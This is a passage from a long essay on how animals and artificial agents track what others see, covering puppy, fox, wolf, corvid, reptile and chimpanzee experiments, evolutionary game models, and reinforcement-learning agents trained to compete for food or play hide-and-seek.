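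Emily Bray, Evan MacLean and their colleagues looked for a genetic influence within dogs. They tested 375 eight-week-old puppies from a programme that breeds assistance dogs. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the puppies found hidden food 67% of the time when a person gestured to them, compared with about 49% in a control test for smell. They succeeded from the first trial and did not improve with practice.

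The researchers knew how the puppies were related, so they could estimate heritability, which is the share of the variation in a group that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Heritability was over 40% both for following a pointing gesture and for how long a puppy looked at a person talking to it. That figure depends on how varied the animals' lives are. If genes contribute 4 units of variance and everything else contributes 6, heritability is 40%. If the same puppies grew up in such different homes that everything else contributed 16, heritability would fall to 20%. Puppies from one breeding programme have fairly similar lives, so the figure may be lower for dogs in general.

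Heritability also doesn't explain why dogs differ from wolves. Because the behaviour is heritable, breeders could select for it today, but this doesn't show that anyone did so thousands of years ago. Long, strong selection can reduce heritability by using up genetic variation. Dogs have four legs for genetic reasons, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because almost all dogs have the same genes for it.

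Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, doubt that the tests measured a social skill. The person's finger stayed near the cup while the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to where something had caught its eye. The pointing test always followed a very similar test in which the person put a block beside the cup. Performance in the block test was much less heritable, at under 20%, although both tests should have required the same understanding of people. Cimarelli and Range suggest that the puppies were tired by the time of the pointing test, and that those with longer attention spans did better. In the looking test, the talking person was the only interesting thing in the pen, and a moving object might have held the puppies' attention just as well.

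The puppies also had contact with people every day, and their breeders had been asked to start handling exercises when the puppies were five days old. Eight weeks of this gives a puppy many chances to learn that good things happen near human hands.

Experience later changes how dogs respond to pointing. In *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity*, pups living on the streets were the most likely to follow a nearby pointing finger, and juveniles mostly did not. Adults were more likely to follow the finger if it had led them to food on the previous trial. Pups did not adjust in this way, and tended to rely even on people who had misled them.

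*Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024) reports that companion dogs of six to seven weeks can also start an exchange with a person by looking at them, without any gesture to prompt them. Dogs look at people more than wolves do, even when both are raised in the same way. In one common test, the experimenter gives the animal a puzzle it can't solve and records how often it looks at a person. Wolves may look less in this test because they keep working on the puzzle for longer. But *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills*, a 2025 review, describes other differences that persistence doesn't explain. Dog pups are less aggressive than wolf pups and more attached to their carers, and some genetic variants linked to dogs' friendliness towards people are associated with extreme sociability in humans.

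### Foxes bred for tameness

Domestication could have produced the skill without anyone selecting for it. In the 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, selecting them only for how readily they approached people without fear or aggression, not for their ability to follow gestures.

Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes tests that Hare and his colleagues published in 2005. When a person pointed to and looked at one of two bowls, 11 tame fox kits did as well at finding food as 11 dog puppies of the same age. The tame kits also did better than kits from a line not bred for tameness, although both lines beat chance. Without a gesture, the tame kits could not reliably find the food.

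Another experiment suggests why the tame foxes did better. A person touched one of two toys in front of 17 kits from each line. The tame kits then tended to touch the same toy, but the ordinary kits didn't. When an object rather than a person moved the toy, the two lines did not differ significantly. The ordinary kits were more likely to choose the toy moved by an object than the one touched by a person. They could evidently see which toy had moved, but may have been wary of one that a person had just handled.

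Hare's team concluded that foxes became better at using gestures as a by-product of selection against fear and aggression, and that the same may have happened in dogs. Domestication would still explain dogs' skill, but early dogs need not have been selected for understanding gestures. Calm dogs may have had more puppies, and calm animals can use the abilities they already have when dealing with people.

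The results don't show that tame foxes understand gestures better than ordinary foxes, which could also use them. Tame foxes may be more willing to go where a human hand has been because they are less frightened. Makowski, in *Famous Fox Domestication Experiment Challenged*, reports critics' objection that the breeding experiment's founding foxes weren't wild. The critics were mainly questioning the idea that tameness brings a set of physical changes. Their objection matters less for the gesture tests, which compared two captive lines, but it makes the foxes a poor guide to the first steps from wild wolf to dog.

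### Wolves that lead and dogs that wait

Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi, who study hand-raised wolves and dogs in Austria, put more weight on wolf ancestry. Wolves hunt, raise pups and defend their territory together, so they have to tolerate one another at close quarters and notice what their partners are doing. Range and Virányi propose, in their canine cooperation hypothesis, that dogs inherited these abilities and that domestication mainly made it easier for dogs to accept people as partners. Wolves that get used to people early enough should therefore also pay attention to them and work with them.

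Some of the evidence fits this view. In a 2013 experiment described by Scientific American, wolves, like dogs, learned from people. Wolves also tend to do better than dogs at solving problems with a partner of their own species, which is hard to explain if domestication made dogs more cooperative in general.

Range and Virányi's team later ran the string-pulling experiment in which wolves tended to lead and dogs tended to wait for the person. Both species cooperated successfully. The team suggested that people had favoured dogs that deferred to them, because such dogs caused fewer conflicts.

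This could help explain why dogs are so sensitive to whether someone is watching. A dog that waits for a person to act has to watch her, which gives it more chances to learn what her posture means. It also has more reason to care how she reacts. But deference affects how an animal uses its knowledge as well as how much it learns, so a wolf that steals food in full view may still know that the person can see it.

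### Gestures are not the same as attention

The puppy and fox experiments tested whether animals follow gestures or look at people. None of them tested whether an animal knows when a person can see it, which *Canine perspective taking* treats as a separate ability.

Dogs may not need to recognise that a person is trying to tell them something in order to follow a point. *ManyDogs 1*, the first large multi-laboratory study of the question, compared two ways of pointing. The person either made eye contact and spoke to the dog before pointing, or cleared her throat and pointed without eye contact. If dogs treat pointing as a message, they should follow it more often after the person has addressed them. The 455 dogs in the main analysis followed the point more often than chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between the two. Espinosa, Hare and colleagues (2024) have since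 released results from 704 dogs at 20 sites in eight countries, in *Data from ManyDogs 1*.

Udell, Dorey and Wynne's 2011 experiment on begging comes closer to testing attention. Scientific American's *Fido Might Not Know What You Do and Do Not See* describes how pet dogs, shelter dogs and the Wolf Park wolves chose between two people, each holding food. One person could see the animal and followed it with her eyes. The other had her back turned or something blocking her view. Both called the animal at the same time, but only the person who could see gave it food. The groups differed in when they preferred her:

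| Why the other person couldn't see | Pet dogs | Shelter dogs | Wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back turned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book in front of her face | Yes | No | No |
| Bucket over her head | Only indoors | No | No |
| Camera in front of her eyes | No | No | No |

The reported medians were nine correct choices out of ten for pet dogs and wolves, and seven for shelter dogs. These figures are probably from the back-turned condition, since the wolves as a group did no better than chance in the others.

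Udell's team thinks the animals had learned which postures usually lead to food. All three groups would have met people with their backs turned, but pet dogs were the most likely to have met people reading. On this account, the camera was a poor test, because people can see through a camera and may reward a dog for looking at it. The bucket result fits less well, because few pet dogs can have learned what to expect from someone with a bucket over her head, yet those tested indoors preferred the person who could see. They may have been responding to that person's visible face or moving eyes, since she kept looking at them.

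Range and Virányi objected that the task was closer to a test of obedience, because both people called the animal, and a dog could reasonably think that anyone who calls its name is paying attention to it. Udell's team replied that they had used only names, not commands. They also argued that critics can't accept the dogs' success as evidence of sensitivity to attention while dismissing the wolves' success on the same task.

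In a second experiment, dogs and wolves learned to beg from a person with a bucket on her shoulder more readily than from one with a bucket on her head. This resembles the test Heyes proposed for ravens, which checks whether animals learn a rule faster when it fits what others can see. But it is less strict than hers, because only one person's face was visible. Animals that had often received food from people with visible faces would also learn to beg from that person faster.

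By the end of their exchange, Udell's team and Miklósi and Topál agreed on many points. Wolves with the right experience respond to some signs of human attention, and how well dogs do depends on their age and upbringing. Domestication may contribute by giving dogs more time to get used to people, after which they learn which human postures matter. The begging test can't show whether dogs learn this more easily than wolves, because the pet dogs had lived in people's homes and the wolves hadn't.

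## Whether competition or cooperation produced these skills

Jays and ravens have to deal with thieves, while dogs have to deal with people. If both groups respond to what others can see, they may have developed this ability under different pressures or under the same one.

Biologists usually discuss this as a question about convergent evolution. *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes* (Seed, Emery and Clayton, 2009) defines convergent evolution as unrelated organisms independently developing similar adaptations to similar conditions. To show that it happened, researchers need evidence that the common ancestor lacked the trait, that the trait does the same job in both lineages, and that a similar pressure favoured it in each. Bird and bat wings easily meet this standard. Birds support theirs with the whole forelimb and bats mainly with four long fingers, but both use them to fly. Mental abilities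 are harder to compare, because two animals can behave alike for different reasons, and dissecting a jay doesn't reveal how it judges a rival.

*The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) is the best-known case that corvids and apes evolved similar minds independently. A crow's brain is about as large for its body size as a chimpanzee's. Emery and Clayton argue that both groups reason about causes, apply what they learn flexibly, imagine things they can't currently see and plan ahead. A mammal's cortex has layers of cells, while the matching parts of a bird's brain have clusters, so they conclude that the two groups evolved similar minds despite differences in brain structure. They suggest that both groups faced similar problems, such as finding perishable food and keeping track of relationships in a group.

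Their main evidence for imagination and planning in social life is the re-caching experiment with jays that had stolen food, so this part of their case is only as strong as the comparison between three groups of seven birds.

In 2005 Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello proposed that domestication gave dogs some of the skill with gestures that human children have and chimpanzees mostly lack, making it a case of convergent evolution. The hand-raised wolves that followed pointing make this less certain, since dogs may have inherited much of the ability from their wolf ancestors. It is also unclear whether dogs and children understand pointing in the same way. Children usually take it as a message, while dogs followed it just as often when the person had not addressed them first.

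### Emus look behind barriers, alligators don't

Until recently, ravens, rooks and starlings were the only birds known to look behind a barrier to see what another was looking at, so it was reasonable to think that corvids had acquired this skill because of their complicated social lives. Zeiträg, Reber and Osvath (2023), in *Gaze following in Archosauria*, tested this idea by studying species from much older lineages. They compared alligators, which belong to the living group most closely related to birds, with emus, rheas and tinamous, whose brains have changed least since the first birds. They also included red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, from another old lineage.

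Six animals of each species took part. In each trial, the subject faced another member of its species through a mesh. The experimenters drew the other animal's gaze upwards, sideways or behind a barrier, using a laser dot, food or a ball that only that animal could see. As in the laser experiment with young ravens, some control trials had no lure and others had no second animal.

All four bird species followed gaze upwards and to the side in 63% to 72% of trials. They also moved round or leaned over the barrier significantly more often when the other bird was looking behind it. Alligators followed gaze in only 24% of the easier trials, and did not follow gaze behind the barrier. When the birds found nothing, they sometimes looked back at the other bird, as young ravens also do. Alligators never looked back.

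The alligators' failure is less certain than the birds' success. An alligator had to walk to one of two barriers and turn round it, whereas an emu only had to lean over. Alligators also responded weakly to gaze in general. Even so, the six alligators had 36 trials between them with a gaze to follow, and would have followed it behind barriers about nine times if they had done so as often as they did to the side or upwards. When another alligator looked up, the subjects turned round and looked behind them. This might be an early form of the same skill or a response peculiar to animals that live at the water's surface.

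If emus, chickens and ravens all inherited the skill, it is at least as old as the split between the two main branches of birds, about 110 million years ago. Zeiträg and colleagues think it may have appeared in feathered dinosaurs more than 160 million years ago. Either way, it is far older than corvids, so their theft of hidden food can't have produced it. Competition over food may instead have shaped how corvids use the skill, such as by remembering which rival watched which tray. But nobody has tested whether emus can remember this too.

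This finding supports the claim that the skill evolved separately in birds and mammals. Alligators and bearded dragons both failed the barrier test, so their common ancestor with mammals probably lacked the skill. But the finding undermines the idea that apes and corvids acquired this particular skill by facing the same social problems.

*Cold-blooded culture?* (Wilkinson, Reber and colleagues, 2025) reports an unpublished result that red-footed tortoises also follow one another's gaze round a barrier. If the result holds up, either tortoises acquired the skill separately or it is older than the dinosaurs and alligators lost it. The result would also be hard to reconcile with any theory that traces the skill to life in groups, because the species lives mostly alone.

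The evidence from mammals is also hard to interpret. Researchers have found barrier-checking in monkeys, apes, wolves and dogs. If primates and canids inherited it from a common ancestor, many other mammals, from rodents to bats, should have it too, but hardly anyone has tested them. Zeiträg and colleagues estimate that the skill arose about 60 million years later in mammals than in birds, but that figure depends on which mammals researchers have tested. If a single experiment found the skill in rats, the estimated gap could become much smaller.

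All five species in the 2023 experiment live in groups, including the alligators, so group living alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Zeiträg's team proposes an explanation based on the cerebellum, which helps an animal predict the results of its own movements. An emu has about 20 times as many neurons there as a Nile crocodile, and the team suggests that birds extended such predictions to what others do. If so, birds could follow gaze around barriers because they had become warm-blooded, sharp-eyed animals with many neurons, and neither competition nor cooperation would have had to select for the skill directly.

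The same researchers say that looking behind a barrier doesn't require an animal to represent what another sees or knows. We can therefore infer little from the skill's great age about when animals began to treat rivals as informed or ignorant, if they do.

### Flocks, territories and stored seeds

Corvids offer a better test of the competition account because some species depend heavily on stored food and others store hardly any, and some live in flocks while others defend territories. Emery and Clayton describe an arms race between stealing stored food and protecting it, in which improvement in one favours improvement in the other. Each bird both stores and steals. If this race produced the skills, they should be most developed where birds store a lot of food among neighbours who can steal it.

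Researchers have compared several species on a thief's skill, remembering where another bird hid its food:

| Species | Social life | Dependence on stored food | Memory for another bird's hiding places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyon jay | Large flocks | High | Accurate after one and two days |
| Mexican jay | Family groups | Moderate | Accurate after one and two days |
| Western scrub-jay | Partly territorial | Moderate | Highly accurate |
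| Clark's nutcracker | Mostly territorial | Very high | No better than chance after one day |

Clark's nutcrackers show that storing food doesn't by itself make a bird good at stealing it. One nutcracker can hide 30,000 seeds and find them up to six months later, but it soon forgets where it saw another bird hide food. The nutcrackers could still find their own stores after two days, so a bad memory doesn't explain the poor result. Living close to others seems to matter more, although scrub jays do very well without living in flocks, and Emery and Clayton call the results of a further comparison ambiguous.

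Four species are too few to separate these influences, especially because they are all related. The comparison also measures memory, not whether a bird considers what its rivals have seen.

Researchers have also tested gaze following in two colonial species, rooks and jackdaws. In the 2022 review by Zeiträg and colleagues, ravens and rooks pass the barrier test but fail to use gaze to find hidden food, while jackdaws do the reverse. Jackdaws store much less food than the other two, so hiding food may make a bird attend to what lies behind barriers. Ravens also develop this ability at about the age when they start hiding food behind things, according to the review.

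But jackdaws also failed to follow gaze into the distance, which tortoises and geckos can do. If nearly all birds inherited both skills, either jackdaws lost them or the tests missed them. A poor test seems more likely than the loss of something so basic. *Gaze following in pigeons increases with the number of demonstrators* (2025) reports that pigeons follow one another's gaze, but only one of its three experiments found this clearly, so a single test could miss the skill.

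A link with food storing is also hard to establish because species that store little food today might have kept abilities that evolved for storing it. Seed and colleagues think that the ancestor of all corvids already hid food, so species such as the jackdaw have probably lost most of the habit. A convincing comparison would give the same test to many species, including several pairs of close relatives in which one stores food and the other doesn't. *Development of cognition in corvids* found that 20 years of research on how corvids' abilities develop covered 16 species, and that few of the studies examined the effect of social life.

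Evidence from brain size supports the competition account better in primates than in birds. Primate species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, as do those in which observers report more deception. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in 1976 that competition works like a ratchet, because when some animals become more cunning, the others benefit from becoming more cunning too. In birds, Seed and colleagues report no clear link between group size and brain size. The birds with the largest brains for their body size are those that pair for many years or help to raise others' young. This suggests that coordinating with a partner may matter more to birds than outwitting other members of a large group, though large brains could equally have made long partnerships easier to manage.

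### Jackdaws and courting jays

If cooperation with a partner produced some of these skills, birds should show them when they have no food to protect. Jackdaws are a good species to test because they usually pair for life and their pale irises make it easier to see where their eyes are pointing. In 2009 Auguste von Bayern and Nathan Emery tested hand-raised jackdaws in two situations with a person.

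Jackdaws took longer to fetch food near a stranger when the stranger's eyes were directed at the food than when the stranger was looking away. When a familiar person tried to help them find hidden food, they could use pointing, or a gaze that moved back and forth between them and the food, but not a steady look at the right place.

The jackdaws paid closest attention to eyes when in conflict with someone, although their species is known for its partnerships. The experiment shows that a corvid can be sensitive to eyes without depending much on hidden food, but not that cooperation produced this sensitivity. The birds had also grown up with people, as von Bayern and Emery point out, and might have learned what a human stare means.

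Male Eurasian jays provide a clearer case of cooperation, because they feed their mates during courtship. In 2013 Ljerka Ostojić and three colleagues let females eat their fill of one kind of insect larva, then let the males choose which kind to offer. Males that had watched the female eat gave her relatively more of the other kind. They didn't adjust their choice when they couldn't see what she ate, so they weren't just responding to her behavior while they fed her.

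The male therefore used what he had seen her eat to decide what to give her. He may have understood that she had lost her appetite for that food, or he may have followed a rule against offering what she had just eaten. Such a rule could arise in any species where well-fed females accept one food and refuse another.

Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2014), in *Can male Eurasian jays disengage from their own current desire*, then varied what the males themselves wanted to eat. The males offered the female the right food when they wanted the same thing as she did. When they wanted something different, their own preference biased their choices but did not fully determine them. People make similar mistakes when they judge what others want. The result shows that males don't just offer whatever they would like to eat, though a male following the simple rule could also be distracted by his own appetite.

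The feeding experiments with male Eurasian jays test whether a bird responds to what another bird wants, not what it can see. They are still important for the competition account because, in this species, the evidence from courtship is now better than the evidence from theft. Most repeats of the tests in which jays protected food according to what an onlooker could see or wanted to eat failed, while the males' feeding behaviour recurred in later studies.

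Wild male New Zealand robins, which are not corvids, also give their mates the food the females currently want, as reported in *Male New Zealand robins (Petroica longipes) cater to their mate’s desire* (2017). The females may signal what they want, in which case the males have little to work out. *Azure-winged magpies’ decisions to share food* (2020) reports that these magpies, which are corvids, take account of whether the other bird already has food, which they can see directly. Helping a partner can therefore reward close attention without requiring any idea of the partner's mind.

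### Chimpanzees as rivals and as partners

The strongest experimental support for competition comes from chimpanzees. In 2004 Hare and Tomasello gave them similar tasks in cooperative and competitive forms. In one experiment, food was hidden in one of two containers. A helpful person pointed to the right container in the cooperative form, and in the competitive form a person who had been acting as a rival reached for it but couldn't get to it. The two arm movements looked much alike, yet the chimpanzees found the food more often after the rival's failed reach.

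Hare and Tomasello suggested that because wild chimpanzees constantly compete for food, natural selection might have prepared them to learn from rivals but not from helpers.

The chimpanzees' mood during the test could also explain the result. A rival makes food seem scarce, and an animal that fears losing it may concentrate harder. In the same study, chimpanzees were also better at telling places apart when they were competing. That task doesn't require much insight into a rival, so the improvement looks like an effect of attention or motivation. The two gestures also differed in how easy they were to interpret, even though the arm movements looked alike. Someone straining to reach a container obviously wants what is inside, while a chimpanzee has to learn what pointing is for.

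Chimpanzees can also do better with a helper who makes sounds or walks up to the food. This result, discussed in the review by Zeiträg and colleagues, suggests that the chimpanzees could already follow the helper's gaze but had not connected it with food.

Marmosets offer a check on the evolutionary explanation because these small monkeys raise their young cooperatively. If a species' history determined its performance, they should do well with a helper. According to the same review, they fail the ordinary version of the container task but pass a competitive one. In the ordinary version they look at the right container but don't find the food, perhaps because they treat another's stare as a claim to it. If both a competitive ape and a cooperative monkey do better against a rival, competitive tests may just be a better way to find out what an animal understands.

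Dogs seem to show the opposite pattern, since they follow helpful pointing easily but did poorly when competing with a woman for food under cups. This would fit an evolutionary history of working with people, but it would fit a pet dog's daily life equally well, since people often help it get food and rarely compete with it. The difference may also reflect difficulty, because the cup game was much harder than following a pointing finger.

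To separate the effects of evolutionary history from those of motivation, experimenters would have to give the same animals competitive and cooperative versions of a task, along with a control task that doesn't involve other minds. If competition improved performance only on the social task, that would point to a specialised skill. Comparing species with different social lives but similar experience of people would also help. For now, the chimpanzee result is useful for designing tests but is weak evidence about how these skills evolved. It is also a reason for caution about corvids, because researchers have nearly always tested them as rivals, so their best recorded performances would almost inevitably come from competitive tests.

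### Simulated players who model one another

Experiments on living animals can't repeat their evolution, but computer models can show when predicting others by modelling their minds would be an advantage. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players that differed in how deeply they did this. A level-0 player only tracks how often its opponent makes each choice. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level 0 and works out what that opponent must have learned from the game so far. A level-2 player must first work out whether its opponent is level 0 or level 1, and higher levels follow the same pattern.

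One of the games was hide and seek, with two hiding places. The seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider, and the hider wins by choosing the other one. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that a level-0 seeker has come to expect the hider on the left with a probability of 0.7. Its expected payoffs are:

left: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

right: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

The seeker will usually search on the left. The players choose the better option most of the time, and more reliably when its advantage is bigger. A level-1 hider has kept the same record of its own moves, so it can predict the seeker's choice and hide on the right.

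The second game rewarded coordination. The players preferred different options, but both did better if they chose the same one. Devaine and colleagues let every pairing of levels 0 to 4 play each game 500 times, with up to 512 rounds each time. They then used the average scores to simulate evolution, with types that scored above average becoming more common.

In hide and seek, deeper players beat shallower ones. Level 0 died out first, followed by levels 1, 2 and 3, until only level 4 remained. Level 4 was the deepest in the simulation, so the result doesn't show where the process would stop. The advantage shrank as the gap between two players grew, because a very deep player has more possibilities to consider and learns less from each move.

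In the coordination game, the population evolved to a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Two level-0 players failed to coordinate, as did two level-1 players, but players of different levels coordinated well. A player also lost nothing when its partner had greater depth, since both benefited from being predictable, so evolution did not keep favoring greater depth. When the simulated animals played both games, a large enough share of cooperation kept the population mostly at levels 1 and 2.

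These results support part of the competition account, since competition can lead to deeper modelling of others than cooperation can. But some modelling was useful in both the competitive and the cooperative game, so finding it in an animal doesn't show which pressure produced it.

Devaine and colleagues also added players that repeated whatever had brought them rewards. These players lasted only when games were very short, because in longer games the others learned to predict them. A jay that seldom meets the same thief twice is in something like a short game and might do well enough with habits, but if it has the same few neighbours for years, they could learn to predict what it does.

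In 2013, Harmen de Weerd, Bart Verheij and Rineke Verbrugge, who had also helped to build the virtual jay, reached a similar conclusion about competition. In four competitive games, their simulated agents clearly benefited from modelling an opponent, and benefited again from considering that the opponent might be modelling them. A third level of modelling added little. In later simulations of a cooperative game, in which two agents had to invent a way to communicate, agents could succeed without modelling their partner, but those that did model their partner succeeded sooner.

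In another model, thinking ahead survived only if it was imperfect. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which two players take turns either ending the game and keeping the larger share or passing and letting the total grow. Players who reason perfectly foresee that someone will end the game on the last turn, so each has a reason to end it one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player ends the game immediately. Limited reasoning spread through the population when players could make mistakes about what others would do.

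In all of these models, the players learn about one another only from past choices, not by sight, whereas a jay can look at where its rival is sitting. The main models also apply no penalty for a deeper player's extra thinking, although neurons use energy and learning takes time.

### When a jay should move its food

The costs matter because a simple habit may bring nearly all the benefit of understanding a rival. Consider a jay deciding whether to move a worm that it has hidden. It should do so if

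(p − q) × V > c

Here p is the chance that a thief takes the worm if the jay leaves it where it is, q is the chance if the jay moves it, V is the worm's value to the jay, and c is what the jay loses by moving it, in time, energy and the risk of being seen.

Suppose the worm is worth 10 units, moving it uses up 2, and a moved worm has a 10% chance of being stolen. If a rival saw the original hiding place, a worm left there has a 60% chance of being stolen. Moving it then reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 10 = 5 units, for a net gain of 3. If no rival saw the hiding place, the chance of theft there is only 15%, so moving the worm reduces the expected loss by just 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, for a net loss of 1.5.

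Now suppose the jay hides 100 worms, 50 of them in private and 50 with another bird nearby. The other bird can see the hiding place in 40 of those 50 cases, and something blocks its view in the other 10. Compared with never moving anything, three ways of deciding give these results:

| What the jay does | Worms moved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every worm | 100 | 40 × 3 − 60 × 1.5 = 30 |
| Moves worms hidden with another bird nearby | 50 | 40 × 3 − 10 × 1.5 = 105 |
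| Moves only worms that another bird could see it hide | 40 | 40 × 3 = 120 |

A jay with the habit of moving its food after other birds have been present gets 105 of the possible 120 units, or about 88%. A jay that works out what others can see gets all 120, a gain of 15 units over 100 worms. If growing and running the brain needed for this uses more than 0.15 units per worm, selection will favour the habit.

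The habit works less well if other birds are often nearby but unable to see. If 25 of the 50 views are blocked instead of 10, a jay following the habit gains 25 × 3 − 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 units, half of the 75 it could get by judging each view correctly. It could still recover much of the difference by adding a second habit, such as ignoring birds behind a bush, without any general idea of seeing.

These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones in the wild by recording how often a nearby bird has a clear view and how often it later steals the food. If competition over hidden food favoured perspective taking, the skill should be most developed in species and places where a rival's presence is a poor guide to what it has seen. Examples might include woodland full of obstacles, or a carcass surrounded by ravens, some of them watching from a distance.

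## Artificial agents trained to compete, cooperate or predict each other

Experimenters can train artificial agents under almost any conditions, choosing what earns a reward, who else takes part and what each participant can see. Afterwards they can examine the agents' internal states as well as their behaviour. The simulated players in the evolutionary games of hide and seek already had a program for modelling an opponent, but agents that learn have to acquire that ability or rely on something simpler.

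In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as which squares of a grid contain food, then takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects a larger total, in which later rewards usually count for less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its value. The agent is usually a neural network, which turns observations into actions through layers of adjustable connections. At first it acts mostly at random, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The training pressure is what this process rewards and so tends to produce. An agent will learn to model others only if doing so increases its reward, and even then it may first find a simpler way to get that reward.

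### A dominant that never moves

*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* provided a convenient experimental design for artificial agents, because competition over food gives them a clear goal. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) makes this argument and describes some early results. Labash, Aru and colleagues reported the full experiment in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019).

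The simulated world was a small grid with one piece of food and two "chimpanzees", a dominant and a subordinate. Only the subordinate moved and learned. Both could see a long way, but only in the half of the grid in front of them. The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant couldn't see and lost 1,000 if the dominant could see it. It also lost 0.1 points per step, and a trial ended after 100 steps if it had not eaten, so it lost at most 10 points by leaving the food alone.

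The best agent ate the food in 93.4% of trials where doing so was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of trials where the dominant could see it. This agent received the scene from its own viewpoint and chose movements such as "forward" and "left". Agents that used a fixed map or moved by compass directions learned much less well.

When the researchers trained networks only to answer whether the dominant could see the food, networks given the map passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while those given the subordinate's viewpoint reached about 83% after 20. An agent can therefore do badly in the food test because it has trouble turning the answer into movement.

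Labash and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to tell whether the dominant could see the food. The probe did this reliably in three of the four kinds of agent, so their networks contained that information. However, an agent could hardly have succeeded without it, since the reward depended on that one fact.

The agent didn't need any general idea of seeing to work it out. The grid had no barriers, so a dominant facing east could see the food if

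x(food) > x(dominant)

where x is the distance from the western edge. Similar comparisons cover the other three directions. An agent that had learned all four would pass the test without knowing that a wall can block a view. The dominant also never chased or punished anyone, because the program simply subtracted the points. An arrow painted on the floor would have taught the agent the same lesson.

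Unlike the chimpanzees, the agent had also practised the task many times. Its 20 million training steps made up at least 200,000 trials, and the best kind of agent had about 26,400 possible starting arrangements, so it met each one at least seven times on average. The researchers used the same arrangements for the final test. They call the result "level 0" perspective taking, meaning the right behaviour after extensive training on the same task.

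### Forts, ramps and a rival's next move

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained both sides in a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost one if any was visible. The seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

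The two teams went through six stages. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts by locking boxes together. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had begun to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort. This worked only because the program let agents push themselves along while off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

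No one had rewarded the agents for touching boxes or ramps, so the new tactics came from competition. But we can't tell whether the hiders worked out what seekers could see. The program calculated the lines of sight and gave the hiders the score, so they could learn which arrangements raised it. A fort keeps seekers out as well as blocking their view. A hider behind a wall usually can't see the seeker either, as with the full-height barriers in the jay experiments. One-way screens would help separate these possibilities.

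Baker and colleagues measured behaviour almost exclusively. They gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks, and on three these agents learned faster and did better than untrained agents or agents trained to explore. In one of the other two tasks, the researchers used the agents' internal memory to count boxes that had moved behind a wall, and the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. None of the five tasks tested what an agent knew about another's view.

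*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) describes a more recent competitive experiment in which the researchers built in a model of the rival. Two agents competed for food on an 11-by-11 grid. They couldn't see through walls, and their sight was limited to either two or five squares. One learner had an extra network that watched the rival's movements and produced a map of where it was probably heading, while a plain learner had no such forecast. To train this network, the researchers labelled the rival's earlier moves after each game with the food it eventually reached.

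Both learners trained against a "greedy" rival that went for the nearest food it believed was there. They then also met a "simple" rival that chose food at random, and a "tracker" that could see everything and raced for the food nearest the learner. To find out how much the learner relied on its forecast, the researchers blanked the map in some of the tests. With seven pieces of food behind sectioned walls, an equal share was 3.5. In the settings where both learners trained well, they collected these averages:

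| Rival | Sight in squares | With forecast | Forecast blanked | Plain learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | 3.33 | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| Greedy | 5 | 3.50 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| Simple | 2 | 2.77 | 2.10 | 2.46 |
| Simple | 5 | 2.81 | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Tracker | 2 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| Tracker | 5 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.27 |

The forecast helped against rivals looking for food, including the one the learner had not trained against. It made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a tracker's target depends on where the learner is, which the learner already knows. The forecast also mattered more when the learner could see less. Against the greedy rival, blanking the forecast reduced the learner's food by 1.10 pieces when it could see only a short distance, and by 0.48 when it could see farther.

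Blanking part of the network's input tests whether the agent uses that information, which a probe alone can't do. But the agent had never been given a blank map before, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Each setting had only three training runs, and against the simple rival at short range, the agent's advantage over the plain learner varied a good deal between runs. The simple rival wasn't entirely new, because the forecasting network's earlier training had included its type.

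That earlier training was necessary. In preliminary runs without it, the learner stopped using the forecast while it was still poor and never resumed. Competition therefore didn't guarantee that the agent would use a model of its rival, even when it had one. The model also predicted where the rival was going, not what the rival could see.

The walls stayed in the same places throughout, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar barriers. A similar grid could be used for a version of the goggles test. An agent would explore alone and learn that it can see through yellow walls but not blue ones. It would then compete for food with a rival behind one or the other. Researchers would have a complete record of the agent's experience, which they don't have for a raven.

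### A network that only watches

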